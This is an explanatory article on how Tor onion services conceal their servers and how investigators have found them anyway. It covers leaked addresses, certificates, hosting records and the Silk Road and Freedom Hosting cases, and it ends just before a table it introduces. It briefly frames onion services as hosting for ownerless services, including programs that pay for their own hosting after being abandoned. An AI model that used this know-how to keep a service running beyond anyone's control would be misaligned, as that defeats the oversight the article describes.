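# Tor onion services as hosting for ownerless services, and how they have been located

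## How Tor hides the location of a server

Tor is free software and a network of volunteer-run computers that people use to reach the internet without showing where they are. The computers, called relays, pass along other people's traffic. Tippe and Tippe (2024), in *Onion Services in the Wild*, put their number at more than 7,500. A user's Tor program picks several relays, typically three, and builds a path through them called a circuit. The program wraps every message in layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer. Whoever runs a relay therefore learns only which machines come directly before and after it on the circuit. The owner of a website at the far end sees a visit from the last relay.

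This arrangement hides visitors, and onion services extend it to hide servers too. An onion service is a website, chat server or other program accepting connections that people can reach only through Tor, without learning its network address. Its name ends in .onion. Older sources call it a hidden service, as Tor's own specifications still do.

Someone trying to find out who runs an ordinary website can start with its domain name or its server's IP address. The domain name leads to a registrar, which has a customer on file. The IP address, the number that routers use to deliver traffic to a machine, leads to the hosting company that owns or rents out the machine. The operator of an onion service, by contrast, generates its name on a computer without a registrar, and visitors never see the server's IP address.

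That makes onion services an obvious choice for hosting an ownerless service, one that keeps running although no identifiable person or company controls it or answers for it. An onion service is not necessarily ownerless, because the term describes only how visitors reach a server, not whether anyone will respond to a complaint or a court order. A newspaper that collects anonymous tips over Tor, for example, runs an onion service under its own name. A server that gathers stolen passwords for an unknown criminal is ownerless in this sense, and so is a program that keeps paying for its own hosting after the person who started it has abandoned it.

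### The machine behind the name

Tor hides the location of an onion service's server, but the service still needs a server. Tor's relays carry the service's traffic and store a short signed notice on how to reach it, but they don't store its pages or run its programs. Those are on a computer in a data centre or a spare room, where a hosting company or household supplies the electricity and internet connection. That company or household can switch the computer off, even if it doesn't know what the computer does.

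An onion service could realistically run from a spare room. An ordinary web server has to accept incoming connections, which office and campus firewalls often block. The Tor Project, which develops Tor, explains in its introduction to the protocol that an onion service makes only outgoing connections, so it works from behind such a firewall. The web server needs no changes either. In the original design, described in Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson's *Tor* (2004), the operator runs a standard web server, and a Tor program passes visitors' requests to it. This is convenient, but it means that the software answering strangers' requests was often not written with secrecy in mind.

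### One connection, step by step

The Tor Project's example is a local newspaper that sets up SecureDrop, a system for receiving documents from anonymous sources, as an onion service. A visitor wants to send the newspaper evidence of tax fraud. Although this service has an owner, the protocol works the same way for an ownerless one.

Before any of this starts, the newspaper's server connects to a guard, the first relay on every circuit it builds. According to the Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification*, a Tor program connects directly only to guards. It keeps the same guards for a long time because changing them often would give a hostile relay more chances to be chosen as the first relay on a circuit. The Tor Project suggests a guard lifetime of 120 days and three primary guards.

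Within the Tor network, only the guard's operator sees the server's real IP address. The operator also sees the second relay on each circuit. Perry (2023), in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol*, adds that the timing and volume of the opening messages are distinctive enough for the operator to recognise an onion service almost without error. The operator then knows that an onion service runs at that IP address, but not which one.

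The newspaper's internet provider sees the same connection from outside. Most relays' addresses are public (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026, *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)*), so the provider can list which of its customers exchange data with Tor, how much, and when. The contents and the onion address stay encrypted. What the provider sees hardly changes during the steps that follow, because all of the server's circuits through a guard share one encrypted connection to that guard. The volume of traffic does change, and volume alone can attract attention. Perry writes that in one German case, traffic measurements reportedly helped investigators single out a data centre that sent out large amounts of Tor traffic and turned out to serve drug markets.

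The server first chooses introduction points, which are relays that receive connection requests and forward them. It picks three by default and builds a circuit to each. *The Cost of Stability* (Constantinides and Rahimi, 2026) lists the relays on such a circuit in order: the guard, a second relay that the service also keeps for some days (part of a defence Tor's developers call vanguards), a middle relay, and the introduction point. These circuits stay open for 18 to 24 hours, whereas an ordinary Tor circuit lasts about ten minutes. An introduction point's operator sees the middle relay and a new public key that the newspaper made for that introduction point, neither of which reveals the server's location. The newspaper's name is less well protected, because anyone with the onion address can look up its introduction points, so an operator can check a list of known addresses to find which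 ones the relay serves.

Next the server publishes a descriptor, a signed record that lists the three introduction points and the keys a visitor needs to contact them. The server uploads it through another circuit to a few directory relays. The service's key, the current time period and a shared random value determine which relays those are, so the set changes periodically. The Tor Project's *Protocol overview* explains that if the directories were fixed, an attacker could remove a service from the network by disabling them. A directory relay's operator sees an encrypted document filed under a key that changes from day to day. An operator who does not already have the onion address cannot read the document, and so learns neither the service's name nor its introduction points.

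The visitor has to find the address outside the protocol, for example on the newspaper's public website or from a friend. Her Tor Browser calculates the day's key from the address, requests the descriptor through a separate circuit, decrypts it and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the descriptor came from whoever holds the private key for that address, but she has to rely on the place where she found the address to know that the key holder is the newspaper. The directory relay's operator sees that somebody requested this descriptor and that the request came from the last relay in her circuit.

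Her browser now picks a relay as the rendezvous point, where her circuit and the newspaper's will meet. It builds a circuit to that relay and leaves a one-time secret there, which is a random string. The relay's operator sees the string and the previous relay in her circuit, but nothing yet connects either with the newspaper.

The browser sends a request through a separate circuit to one of the three introduction points. The request contains the name of the rendezvous point, the one-time secret and the first half of a key exchange, in which two parties agree on a shared encryption key. These parts are encrypted so that only the newspaper's server can read them. The introduction point's operator can see that a request has come in for one of the services that use the relay, but cannot see who sent it or where the two sides will meet. The relay then forwards the request to the server through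 the standing circuit.

The server can ignore the request. At a minimum, it checks that the sender has read the encrypted part of the descriptor, and it must never accept the same request twice, since an introduction point could otherwise replay old ones. If it accepts, it builds a new circuit to the rendezvous point and sends the secret and its half of the key exchange. The rendezvous point matches the two secrets, joins the circuits, and then copies encrypted data between them. Dingledine and colleagues write that it "can't recognize Alice, Bob, or the data they transmit", where Alice is the visitor and Bob is the operator.

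The finished connection runs through six relays. The visitor chose three, the last of which is the rendezvous point, and the server chose the other three. The introduction point is no longer involved, and the newspaper's pages never pass through it. The designers split the work partly to protect volunteers, because a relay that only forwards requests does not serve anybody's objectionable files.

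The visitor can see everything the web server sends her, because the encryption ends at her browser, and she can request whatever she likes as often as she likes. Her own internet provider can see that she uses Tor. Her guard's operator can also tell from the timing and volume of the opening messages that she is visiting an onion service, but not which one. By downloading a large file, she can increase the traffic on the newspaper's line at a time she chooses. The newspaper's provider can measure the increase without knowing what caused it.

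### Addresses and keys

An onion address is a public key in written form. A public key belongs to a pair: the holder of the private half can sign documents, and anyone with the public half can check the signatures. The encoding is short enough to give in full, as the Tor Project's *Encoding onion addresses [ONIONADDRESS]* defines it:

`onion_address = base32(PUBKEY | CHECKSUM | VERSION) + ".onion"`

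An onion address encodes a 32-byte public key, a two-byte checksum that catches typing errors, and a one-byte version number, for a total of 35 bytes, or 280 bits. Base32 uses one character for every five bits, so the encoded string is always 56 characters long.

Version 2 addresses had only 16 characters, which encoded the first 80 bits of a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of the service's 1,024-bit key. In June 2021, Goulet marked them as deprecated in Tor's address specification (*address-spec*) and added the definition of version 3. With enough computation, an attacker could find a second key with the same 80-bit fingerprint and take over a version 2 address. A version 3 address contains the whole key, which prevents this attack. Version 2 directory relays could also read the service's key in the descriptors they stored, and so could collect the addresses of services whose operators had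 never advertised them. Version 3 prevents this by using daily keys and encrypting the descriptors.

Each day, the service's software derives a "blinded" signing key from its master identity key, the one in its address. Anyone who knows the address can calculate the public half of the blinded key, and nobody else should be able to. The blinded key signs a third key, the descriptor signing key, which stays on the server and signs the descriptors.

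An operator can also restrict who can find the service. In the Tor Project's "restricted discovery mode", the software encrypts the descriptor a second time for a list of approved visitors, so a stranger who has the address still cannot learn the introduction points. This suits a service with a known group of users, but a newspaper that wants tips from the public cannot use it.

No registrar can suspend or reassign an onion address, because no registrar issued it. The address is tied to the service's key rather than to the machine, so an operator who keeps a copy of the key can move to another hosting company and reopen under the same address. Losing the only copy of the key means losing the address permanently.

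Anyone who copies the private key can pose as the service. As a partial remedy, the protocol lets an operator store the master key offline and put only signing material for a number of future periods on the server. A thief could then impersonate the service only until that material ran out. The private half of each blinded key must also stay off the server, because it is enough to calculate the master key. According to the Tor Project's specification, its developers had not implemented offline keys as of version 0.3.2.1-alpha, an early release with version 3 services. Offline storage also requires someone to supply new signing material, so a service that runs unattended would have to keep its master key on the server, where anyone who seized the machine could get it.

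### What Tor promises

In 2004, Tor's designers, Dingledine and colleagues, assumed an attacker who can watch some of the network's traffic, run relays, break into other relays, and insert, delay, alter or delete data. They wrote that Tor does not protect against an attacker who can watch the whole network.

Tor forwards data almost immediately so that it is fast enough for web browsing. As a result, a burst of traffic that enters the network leaves it a moment later in much the same pattern. Other anonymity systems delay and shuffle messages, which makes them hard to trace even for someone observing the whole network, but is too slow for web browsing. Tor's designers considered adding dummy traffic to obscure these patterns, but left it out because earlier research and experience suggested that it added too much overhead and still did not fully work.

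They also distinguished two kinds of attack. In traffic confirmation, the attacker already suspects that two parties are in contact and watches both ends to see whether the timing and volume of their traffic match. In traffic analysis, the attacker uses traffic patterns to work out where to watch. Tor was designed to prevent traffic analysis. Perry restates the consequence, that an attacker who observes a fraction c/n of the network's entrances and exits should be able to link (c/n)² of the traffic. For a tenth of the capacity at each end, that is one per cent of the traffic.

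This estimate makes onion services look safer than they are. It describes people visiting ordinary websites, where an attacker has to be in a position to watch both ends of the connection by chance. Anyone can connect to a public onion service, so an attacker can act as the visitor. He then controls one end of the connection and what travels over it, and has only the server's end left to find. Perry argues more broadly that the original model left out attackers who send hidden signals from relay to relay, provoke a service into building new circuits, or use an internet provider's records to see more traffic, and that every significant attack on the Tor protocol in two decades has relied on at least one of these methods. His revised model is still an open proposal.

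Tor is not designed to conceal that a machine is connected to it, which is why the provider in the example can count its Tor-using customers. It is also not designed to remove identifying details from what applications transmit. If the newspaper's web server prints its own IP address on an error page, Tor will encrypt that page and deliver it intact through six relays. Tippe and Tippe conclude that servers behind onion addresses need substantially better security than regular web servers, because details that would be harmless on a normal website can expose the operator. Perry's model excludes leaks through content, certificates and configuration, so preventing them is left to whoever runs the server.

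Operators have no complete official list of the risks. According to a notice on the Tor Project's *Threat Model* page, large parts of the page, including those on onion services, are still missing.

### The parts that can fail

An investigator can locate a server if any one of several separate protections fails. Any visitor can probe the server's software, and the company that supplies the machine usually has a customer file and a payment record, which the Tor protocol does not hide. People's mistakes seem to matter far more than failures of the protocol. Tippe and Tippe examined documents from 136 US court cases involving users and operators of onion services and found that investigators relied mainly on users' mistakes, while attacks on the Tor protocol were exceptionally rare. They found their cases through Justice Department press releases, so the sample leans towards investigations that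 succeeded and that prosecutors were willing to publicise.

Anyone may volunteer a relay, including people looking for the server. They most want to run the service's guard, and a visitor can make the service build new circuits by connecting repeatedly. Even without a hostile relay, someone who can measure traffic on the server's line and knows when visitors were active may be able to locate it. Someone who steals the service's key gains its name and the trust of its visitors, but the key does not reveal where the server is.

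The 2004 paper listed resistance to floods of traffic among the benefits of a hidden address, since attackers who do not know where a server is cannot send traffic to it directly. They can still send requests through its introduction points, and each request the server accepts makes it complete a key exchange and build a circuit. Tor's developers have since added client puzzles, small computations that visitors can solve to get priority when a service is under load.

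## Servers that revealed their own address

An investigator can start to locate an onion service by opening the site and reading what the server sends back. If the response includes the server's IP address, or the server also answers people who contact that address directly, the investigator does not need to attack Tor. *CARONTE* (Matic, Kotzias and Caballero, 2015) calls these disclosures location leaks.

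### From a clue to a confirmed address

The investigator first needs a candidate, an IP address or domain name that might belong to the machine hosting the onion service, and then tests it. One web server can run several sites at a single IP address, and it chooses between them by a name that the browser includes in each request. So the investigator connects to the candidate address over the open internet and gives the onion address as the name. If the onion service's page comes back, the machine at that IP address serves it.

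Some servers that host onion services also accept connections from outside Tor, so anyone who scans the internet's addresses or happens on the right one sees the same pages as a Tor user. Others run an onion service alongside an ordinary website. When a visitor requests a hostname that such a server doesn't recognise, the server may return the ordinary site, which often contains its own domain name. A public DNS lookup then gives the IP address for that domain.

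Error and status pages can also reveal a server's address. A program that fails may print technical details meant for its developer, sometimes including an IP address. That address could belong to another machine, so the investigator still has to apply the test.

Many pages also refer to images, websites and email addresses outside Tor. Tor Browser fetches outside images through Tor, so the visitor's connection doesn't reveal where they are hosted, but their addresses appear in the page's source code. If the operator hosts an image on the same machine as the onion service, the image's address leads to that machine. Account identifiers can also link an onion service to an ordinary website. Matic and colleagues looked for Google analytics and advertising IDs and Bitcoin donation addresses on onion pages, then searched for ordinary websites with the same ones. Anyone can copy a stranger's Bitcoin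 address onto a page, so a shared identifier only suggests a possible location for the server.

The last source is the certificate, a file that a server presents when a visitor opens an encrypted HTTPS connection. It contains a public key, a serial number and usually the names of the sites it covers. An operator who reuses an ordinary website's certificate shows that website's name to every visitor. A certificate without names can be just as revealing, because several organisations regularly scan the internet and record which IP address presented which certificate. An investigator can look up the onion service's certificate in those records to get a list of addresses to test. Replacing the certificate may not help the operator, because many replacements keep the old key and the records can also be searched by key.

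### The tip about Playpen

Playpen was an onion service on which people exchanged images of child sexual abuse. In December 2014, a foreign police agency told the FBI that it suspected a US IP address was associated with the site, according to the FBI's warrant affidavit, which Motherboard quotes in *Here Is the Warrant the FBI Used to Hack Over a Thousand Computers*. The FBI seized a copy of the server in January 2015. The description of the data centre is blacked out in the released affidavit, but a footnote names Centrilogic, a company in Lenoir, North Carolina. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company's obligations to customers and law enforcement prevented it from responding.

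The passages that Motherboard quotes do not explain how the foreign agency got the address. *Operation Pacifier*, a student article that relies on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attributes the discovery to a mistake by Playpen's operator, who had configured the web server to answer on the open internet as well. This account is second-hand, but it fits the tip. Anyone given such a server's address can check it in minutes with an ordinary browser.

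The Playpen server's address led the FBI to a hosting company under the jurisdiction of a US court. Agents then ran the site from a government facility for 13 days and sent its visitors software that reported their real IP addresses.

### The dispute over Silk Road's server

Silk Road was a drug market reachable only through Tor. The FBI closed it in October 2013, and prosecutors charged Ross Ulbricht with running it. His lawyers asked the court to exclude nearly all the evidence, arguing that it stemmed from a search that might have been illegal. The government responded in September 2014 with *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014), which explains how investigators found the server. Tarbell had led the FBI's investigation and had by then left for a private company.

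Tarbell wrote that in early June 2013 he and a colleague typed various entries into Silk Road's login page. The page asked for a username, a password and the solution to a CAPTCHA, an image of distorted characters meant to keep out automated programs. The agents then examined the packets, or small units of data, that came back. Each packet has a header with its source and destination addresses, and some headers, according to Tarbell, contained a source address that belonged to no known Tor relay. When he entered this address in an ordinary browser, Silk Road's CAPTCHA appeared. He concluded that the login page's code was not properly configured for Tor.

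The address belonged to a machine in an Icelandic data centre. US prosecutors asked Iceland for help on 12 June. The Reykjavik police learned that a web hosting company outside the US was leasing the machine, and they recorded a very large volume of Tor traffic to it. They copied its contents on 23 July. The copy contained Silk Road's sales records, private messages and program code, so the FBI clearly had the right machine. People disputed how the agents had got its address.

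Cubrilovic, who had probed Silk Road's security while the site was open, objected in *Analyzing the FBI's Explanation of How They Located Silk Road* that the agents could not have seen the server's address in packet headers. A visitor's computer exchanges packets only with the first relay on its own circuit, whatever the site sends through that circuit. He set up a test onion service, misconfigured it in several ways, and never saw a packet from outside Tor. He also rejected a popular theory that the CAPTCHA had come from an outside supplier, because Silk Road produced the images on the same server and under the same onion address as everything else. He added that the Tor Project guide Tarbell had cited on leaks was about the programs people use to browse through Tor, not about onion services.

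The objection about headers follows from how Tor builds circuits. It rules out Tarbell's account as worded, but not a leak. Cubrilovic thought the address had more likely appeared inside a page. Reddit users had warned on 27 March and 3 May 2013 that Silk Road was exposing its address, and the second warning included a list of the server's internal settings that had appeared on the login page. These dates closely match a log that investigators found on Ulbricht's computer. Tarbell quotes entries about leaked addresses from 25 March, 3 May and 26 May, and Ulbricht changed servers each time. Cubrilovic suggested that the agents either came across a similar list or typed something into the login form that forced the server to produce one. Either way, they would have captured the address in their traffic. If they had forced the server to disclose it, the FBI would also have had a reason to be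 vague, since doing so raises legal questions that reading a public page does not. Cubrilovic had no record of such a request and relied only on the coincidence of dates and the declaration's mention of "miscellaneous entries".

The defence asked for the agents' records. Prosecutors replied on 23 September 2014 that they knew of only one contemporaneous record, 19 lines from the server's access log covering about two minutes on 11 June 2013. Joshua Horowitz, one of Ulbricht's lawyers, who had a technical background, compared those lines with the files on the seized machine (Horowitz, 2014, *Declaration of Joshua J. Horowitz*). He found that Silk Road ran on two machines: a front-end server that dealt with visitors, and the Icelandic server, which held the market's data and passed it to the front end. The Icelandic server was configured to refuse requests for the market from every address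 except its own and the front end's.

The 19 lines also recorded visits to a different page, the login screen of phpMyAdmin, a common database management tool. Horowitz counted 3,348 lines showing access from outside addresses among the about 168 million log lines that the defence received. All of them were requests for phpMyAdmin or attempts to break in. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, interpreted the files the same way for Krebs on Security (2014). He noted that even a visit to phpMyAdmin did not explain how the agents found the server's address, because they must already have known it to make the visit.

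The settings left the server more exposed than Horowitz and Weaver thought. Errata Security's *Reading the Silk Road configuration* (2014), a blog post by a specialist in internet scanning, reports a test of the same rules on another server. The rule that blocked outsiders did not apply to pages written in the programming language PHP, and Silk Road's login page appears to have been one. The Icelandic machine would also have sent its certificate to anyone who connected, even if it then refused to show a page. Someone scanning the whole internet could therefore have found the machine by its certificate or by searching the pages returned for the site's name. The blogger still did not believe Tarbell, partly because no log line recorded an outside visit to the login page.

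The surviving configuration files may also differ from those in place when the agents found the address. Horowitz, who had no earlier versions, said the market's settings were last changed on 7 June and phpMyAdmin's on 6 July. Tarbell dated the discovery only to "in or about early June". If the agents found the address before 7 June, the surviving market settings cannot prove them wrong. Someone changed the phpMyAdmin file almost four weeks after the agents accessed it on 11 June, so it is not reliable evidence of what they encountered. That change could explain why the surviving file required a password although the log recorded the agents' requests as successful, a discrepancy Errata Security noticed.

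The blogger theorised that an intelligence agency had found the server and that the FBI had then constructed a separate explanation for the court, a practice known as parallel construction. The missing records are compatible with this theory, but careless record-keeping could also explain them. Horowitz thought the letter to Iceland suggested another possibility, that traffic logs from a different server in the same data centre had helped the FBI. Tarbell had denied this, and Horowitz found nothing in his first look at those logs that would have led to the market.

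The court never decided which account was true. *Opinion & Order* (Forrest, 2014), issued on 10 October 2014, denied the defence's motion without a hearing on how the FBI had found the server. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but only a person with a legitimate expectation of privacy in the thing searched can invoke it, and Ulbricht had not claimed such an interest in the Icelandic server. Three days before the ruling, Forrest had given him a final opportunity to do so in a sworn statement. Prosecutors could not have used the statement at trial as evidence of his guilt, but they could have used it to challenge his testimony if he testified. His lawyer declined, and Forrest ruled that Horowitz's technical arguments were therefore "not properly before this Court". She also noted that the amendment does not generally cover searches by foreign police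 in their own countries.

Forrest described Fourth Amendment rights as "rights of a person", which a server cannot have. For a US court to examine how the police found a server, someone has to claim an interest in it. An ownerless service has nobody who will, so even an unlawful search might go unchallenged.

### Scanning for leaks

To measure how common leaks are, Matic and colleagues built an automated tool, CARONTE, and ran it on every onion site they could find through link directories and search engines. Of the 6,426 addresses they collected, 1,974 returned web pages. The tool visited each site, requested a nonexistent page to provoke an error message, and extracted clues to the server's address. It also checked certificates against an archive of 35 million from internet-wide scans.

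This produced 5,462 pairs, each consisting of an onion address and a candidate location. CARONTE tested each pair by comparing the page it received through Tor with the one received directly. It counted a match only if both responses carried the same labels for the server's software and their contents were identical or very similar, and it ignored generic pages such as standard error messages. The 303 pairs that passed located 101 services, or 5 per cent of those tested. Analysing one service took about a minute on an ordinary workstation.

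| Clue | Candidate pairs | Services located | Apparently unintentional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addresses and domain names in pages | 4,704 | 67 | 32 |
| Page titles | 200 | 44 | 20 |
| Certificates | 366 | 30 | 18 |
| Analytics, advertising and Bitcoin identifiers | 192 | 12 | 2 |
| All clues | 5,462 | 101 | 51 |

The rows for located services add up to more than the total because some services leaked in several ways. The last column matters most to anyone trying to hide. About half of the located services had an openly linked counterpart on the ordinary internet, and their operators were probably offering Tor as a convenience to visitors. The other 51 are 2.6 per cent of the services tested, which is a better estimate of how many operators the tool located against their wishes.

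Certificates were a weak point, as 26 of the 50 services that presented one during the scan had certificates naming only sites or addresses on the open internet. Matic and colleagues also found that 21 of the 101 located services ran on machines that also served as Tor relays, though 18 of these 21 operators did not seem to be hiding. Relay addresses are public, so an investigator could test all of them against any onion service without a clue from its pages.

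These figures are more than a decade old and predate version 3 addresses, but version 3 did not change the web servers behind the addresses. Mascherari Press' *OnionScan Report* (2016) looked for the same Bitcoin and analytics identifiers a year after CARONTE and found that the problem persisted and might be more widespread than the first scan had suggested. In six of the 16 court cases against onion service operators that Tippe and Tippe studied, configuration mistakes supplied the identifying lead.

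### Matching the sites of ransomware groups

In 2022, Cisco's security research group, Talos, used similar methods on ransomware groups. These groups encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, and they commonly use onion services to publish stolen files and negotiate with victims.

One group, DarkAngels, had made its own certificate for its onion site. Talos searched for the certificate's serial number in Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and found the same certificate at an address in Singapore. The same site appeared when that address was opened in a browser. A second group, Snatch, advertised an ordinary domain name, but the IP address behind it changed almost daily and did not accept connections when Talos tried it. Talos used Snatch's certificate to find two more addresses at a Swedish hosting company, one of which served the group's page.

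The site of a third group, Quantum, revealed its address through its favicon, the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title. Shodan keeps a digital fingerprint of every icon it collects, and only one other site's icon matched Quantum's. That site was in the Netherlands and showed the same content. An icon is weaker evidence than a certificate because anyone can copy one, so the matching content mattered more here.

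The certificate and icon searches used only what the sites showed to every visitor, but for a fourth group, Nokoyawa, Talos exploited a security flaw. The flaw allowed visitors to the group's site to read private files, and the researchers used it to open the server's login records. They found two addresses from which someone had administered the machine. One belonged to a German hosting company. Talos thought the other might reveal the administrator's real location, which would be more useful to the police than the server's.

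Talos did not report how many sites it had tried without success, so its four cases show that the methods work against professional criminals but not how often they succeed. A match also identifies only the machine that delivers the page, which may be relaying material from another machine, as Silk Road's front-end server did.

### What a scan misses

A scan can only test addresses that somebody has published or shared with the researchers. Matic and colleagues estimated that their collection covered 52 per cent of the web services on Tor. They based this estimate on a nearly complete list that other researchers had compiled in 2013 through a flaw that Tor's developers later fixed. Popular sites were better represented than obscure ones. A service known only to a few people, or to the programs that connect to it, would probably not be in the sample. CARONTE also examined only websites, so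 its 5 per cent figure does not cover chat servers or other programs.

Even on the sites it visited, the tool read only text. It ignored images, which can contain hidden details about where and how they were made, and it did not try to break in as Talos did with Nokoyawa. It could also find the right clue and fail to confirm it, because the test finds no match if a firewall blocks direct connections or if the operator's ordinary website is on a separate machine from the onion service. In the second case, the website may still lead to the operator. The 5 per cent is therefore a minimum for the sites in the sample.

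Finding a leak also depends on timing. The Reddit user who reported Silk Road's leak in March 2013 wrote that it had happened the night before, and by the time of the post Ulbricht had already noted a move to a new server. A scan a week later might have found nothing. Archived scans partly solve this problem. The certificate archive that CARONTE searched combined 68 scans of the internet from October 2013 to February 2015, so a certificate recorded in just one scan could still reveal a server's address long after the operator had removed the certificate.

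## Hosting companies, payments and operators' mistakes

An investigator who has a server's IP address can find the company that hosts it, and that company's records can identify both the machine and the customer. Police who already have a name or a payment can also look for the server that the person rented.

### From an address to a person

Public registers show which company holds an IP address. If it is a hosting company, its staff can look up which machine uses the address and who rents it. They usually also have a billing address, a payment record and a log of the IP addresses from which the customer signed in to the account. A card payment leads to a bank, the billing address to whoever handles the mail there, and a sign-in address to an internet provider.

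American investigators can get such records from an American company with a subpoena, but they cannot order a French or Icelandic company to hand them over. For that they use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence through its own police and courts. US prosecutors had to ask Iceland for help before anyone copied Silk Road's server. US agencies worked with foreign police in 15 of the 16 cases against onion service operators that Tippe and Tippe studied.

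A copy of the server often gives investigators evidence beyond the hosting company's records. The copy of Playpen's server showed that the site's administrator had once logged in directly from a traceable IP address. The hosting account supplied more IP addresses and payment details, which led to further accounts. Agents then watched the homes registered to those IP addresses and checked driver's licence records to identify suspects. In a 2017 case against the people behind several connected abuse sites, investigators caught one administrator by tracing the cryptocurrency used to pay for the server.

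A false name or an untraceable payment can hide the customer's identity, but the hosting company can still unplug the machine. Investigators may therefore shut down an ownerless service without identifying a suspect.

### How the FBI reached Freedom Hosting

Freedom Hosting, a hosting service inside Tor, let people set up onion services on its server without renting a machine or signing a contract with a hosting company. According to *Amended Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Daniels (2013), hosting was free, but new users needed an invitation from an existing one until July 2013, when an option to pay about $5 appeared. The website promised that the server kept no logs, and it told users: "We do not give permission for upload of any illegal files." It also warned that if the police identified the administrator and forced him to help identify users, he would comply: "I will do it to ensure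 my freedom".

Many of the hosted sites distributed images of child sexual abuse. One held almost 1.4 million files by its own count. In *Attorney General v Marques*, an Irish judge, Donnelly (2015), summarised allegations that there were more than 130 such sites in July 2013. US prosecutors later put the number at more than 200.

Daniels wrote only that the FBI had identified an IP address "through investigation in 2013" and that it appeared to be associated with Freedom Hosting. The FBI has not disclosed how it found the address, which belonged to OVH, a hosting company in Roubaix, France. The rest of the investigation is unusually well documented.

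US investigators obtained OVH's customer records through a treaty request. The IP address belonged to a single server, whose only user was a customer named Eric Marques. He had paid with a debit card in his own name from a US bank. His billing address was a rented mailbox in Las Vegas, and the business that ran it forwarded his mail to an address in Dublin. Irish police confirmed that Marques, a dual Irish and US citizen, was associated with the Dublin address, and they saw him there.

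The sign-in log also led investigators to Dublin. It showed that in early June 2013 someone had managed the OVH account from a rented virtual server in the United States. Such a server can hide its user's location, but US authorities could subpoena this one's provider. The provider's records listed Marques as the only subscriber and showed that he had connected on 12 June from an IP address then assigned to his home. He had also rented from OVH in his own name.

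Marques had rented almost 400 servers from OVH. When the contracts expired on 13 June, he renewed only the one the FBI was investigating.

### The copy and the encrypted containers

US investigators received a copy of the server on 22 July 2013, after a supplementary treaty request to France. The server had to go offline during the copying. Freedom Hosting's own website and two of the abuse sites stopped responding as soon as it went offline and came back after it was reconnected. This is strong evidence that the FBI had the right machine, regardless of how it had found the address.

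Most of what the investigators wanted in the copy was in encrypted containers, areas of the disk that they could not read without a password. But they could read some labels. One container held a volume and a virtual machine, or simulated computer, both marked with Freedom Hosting's initials. The virtual machine appeared to run FreeBSD, the operating system that Freedom Hosting named on its website.

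The server had one user account and one authentication key, a file that can replace a password for remote access. The key was labelled "eric@eric-pc". Anyone can give a key any label, so the login records were better evidence. Every login with the key since 28 April had come from the IP address assigned to Marques's home. Earlier connections, back to January 2012, had also come from Irish addresses.

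On 30 July, investigators worked out the password of the server's main account through what Daniels called cryptanalysis, a general term for breaking encryption. They then obtained an unencrypted copy of the server and confirmed that it hosted Freedom Hosting and all the abuse sites under investigation. Encryption had delayed them by eight days but had not hidden who rented the machine, because OVH had that information on file.

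### Marques's arrest and sentence

Irish police searched Marques's apartment on 29 July. According to Donnelly's summary of the police evidence, he ran towards a computer in the corner when they came in. State lawyers later told the High Court that he would not give the police the computer's password, the Irish Examiner reported in *Porn accused withheld password*. Police arrested him on 1 August on a provisional warrant that the United States had requested, according to a later judgment by Donnelly (2017), *Marques -v- The Minister for Justice and Equality*.

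An FBI agent, Brooke Donahue, told an Irish court that the FBI had taken control of Freedom Hosting in July, lost it when Marques changed the access credentials, and regained it in early August. SC Magazine's *FBI takeover of Tor server leads to arrest* reported this testimony and noted that the FBI's method of taking over was still unknown. Krebs on Security (2019), citing the Irish broadcaster RTE, described the lockout as brief and limited to one server. Daniels's complaint does not cover the lockout, so it is unclear whether the password recovered on 30 July let the FBI back in.

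Marques spent more than five years resisting extradition. He offered to plead guilty in Ireland, where he faced shorter maximum sentences, but Irish prosecutors had decided not to charge him. He was transferred to Maryland in March 2019 and pleaded guilty in February 2020 to conspiracy to advertise child pornography. The two sides had agreed on a sentence of 15 to 21 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, in *Dark Web Child Pornography Facilitator Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Conspiracy*. The judge rejected that agreement as "too flawed". In September 2021 he sentenced Marques to 27 years, the top of a revised range, according to the Associated Press in *Man called largest child porn purveyor gets 27-year sentence*.

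Prosecutors said a witness was prepared to testify that Marques had made about $3.6 million from his servers. His lawyers replied that the money came from legitimate web hosting. A second business is plausible given the nearly 400 rented servers, but that doesn't establish which business earned the money.

Because Marques pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which his lawyers could have questioned the FBI about how it found the address.

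### Many services on one machine

Every Freedom Hosting site went down at the same time on the morning of 4 August, as O'Neill reported in *FBI claims responsibility for malware attack that crippled the Dark Web*. When the sites returned, they carried code that exploited a browser flaw to identify visitors. The digital rights group European Digital Rights (EDRi) noted in *FBI was controlling servers located in France* (2013) that the affected sites included some with no connection to abuse images.

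Each site had its own onion address and looked from outside like a separate service, but taking over one server was enough to reach all of them. In *Dark Web Child Pornography Facilitator Sentenced to 27 Years in Federal Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland credited the wider investigation with taking down more than 200 abuse sites and hundreds of others that supported criminal activity.

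The people who ran the hosted sites would have lost them even if they had configured their pages perfectly and never told the host their names, because Marques had used his own debit card. Some knew how much they depended on him. In May 2013, the administrator of one abuse forum told its users that Freedom Hosting had full control over the sites it hosted and had patched some of the forum's files only days earlier.

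Shared hosting also puts the sites' private keys on one server, so whoever takes over that server can impersonate every site on it. A site operator with a separate copy of the key could reopen elsewhere, but visitors could not tell which key holder they had reached.

### Tippe and Tippe's 136 court cases

Freedom Hosting is a single, spectacular case. To find out which methods are typical, Tippe and Tippe searched the US Justice Department's website on 1 September 2023 for "Darknet", "hidden service" and "Tor network". They read all the results for the last two phrases but only the first ten pages for "Darknet", which mostly returned drug cases. The search led to 184 court cases involving Tor. They dropped 48 because the available documents contained too little about the investigation, leaving 136 cases filed between 2011 and 2023.

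Two reviewers with IT security expertise developed a list of investigative methods from the documents, and a third without that background helped check it. All three coded the same ten cases, with agreement of about 0.82 (1 is perfect), and one expert then coded the rest. For each defendant, the researchers also looked for the identifying lead, the clue that connected an anonymous user or operator to a real person.

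The study's percentages correspond to the following numbers of cases. "Everyone else" combines drug vendors, other sellers, customers, site staff, hackers, people involved with abuse images and one spy.

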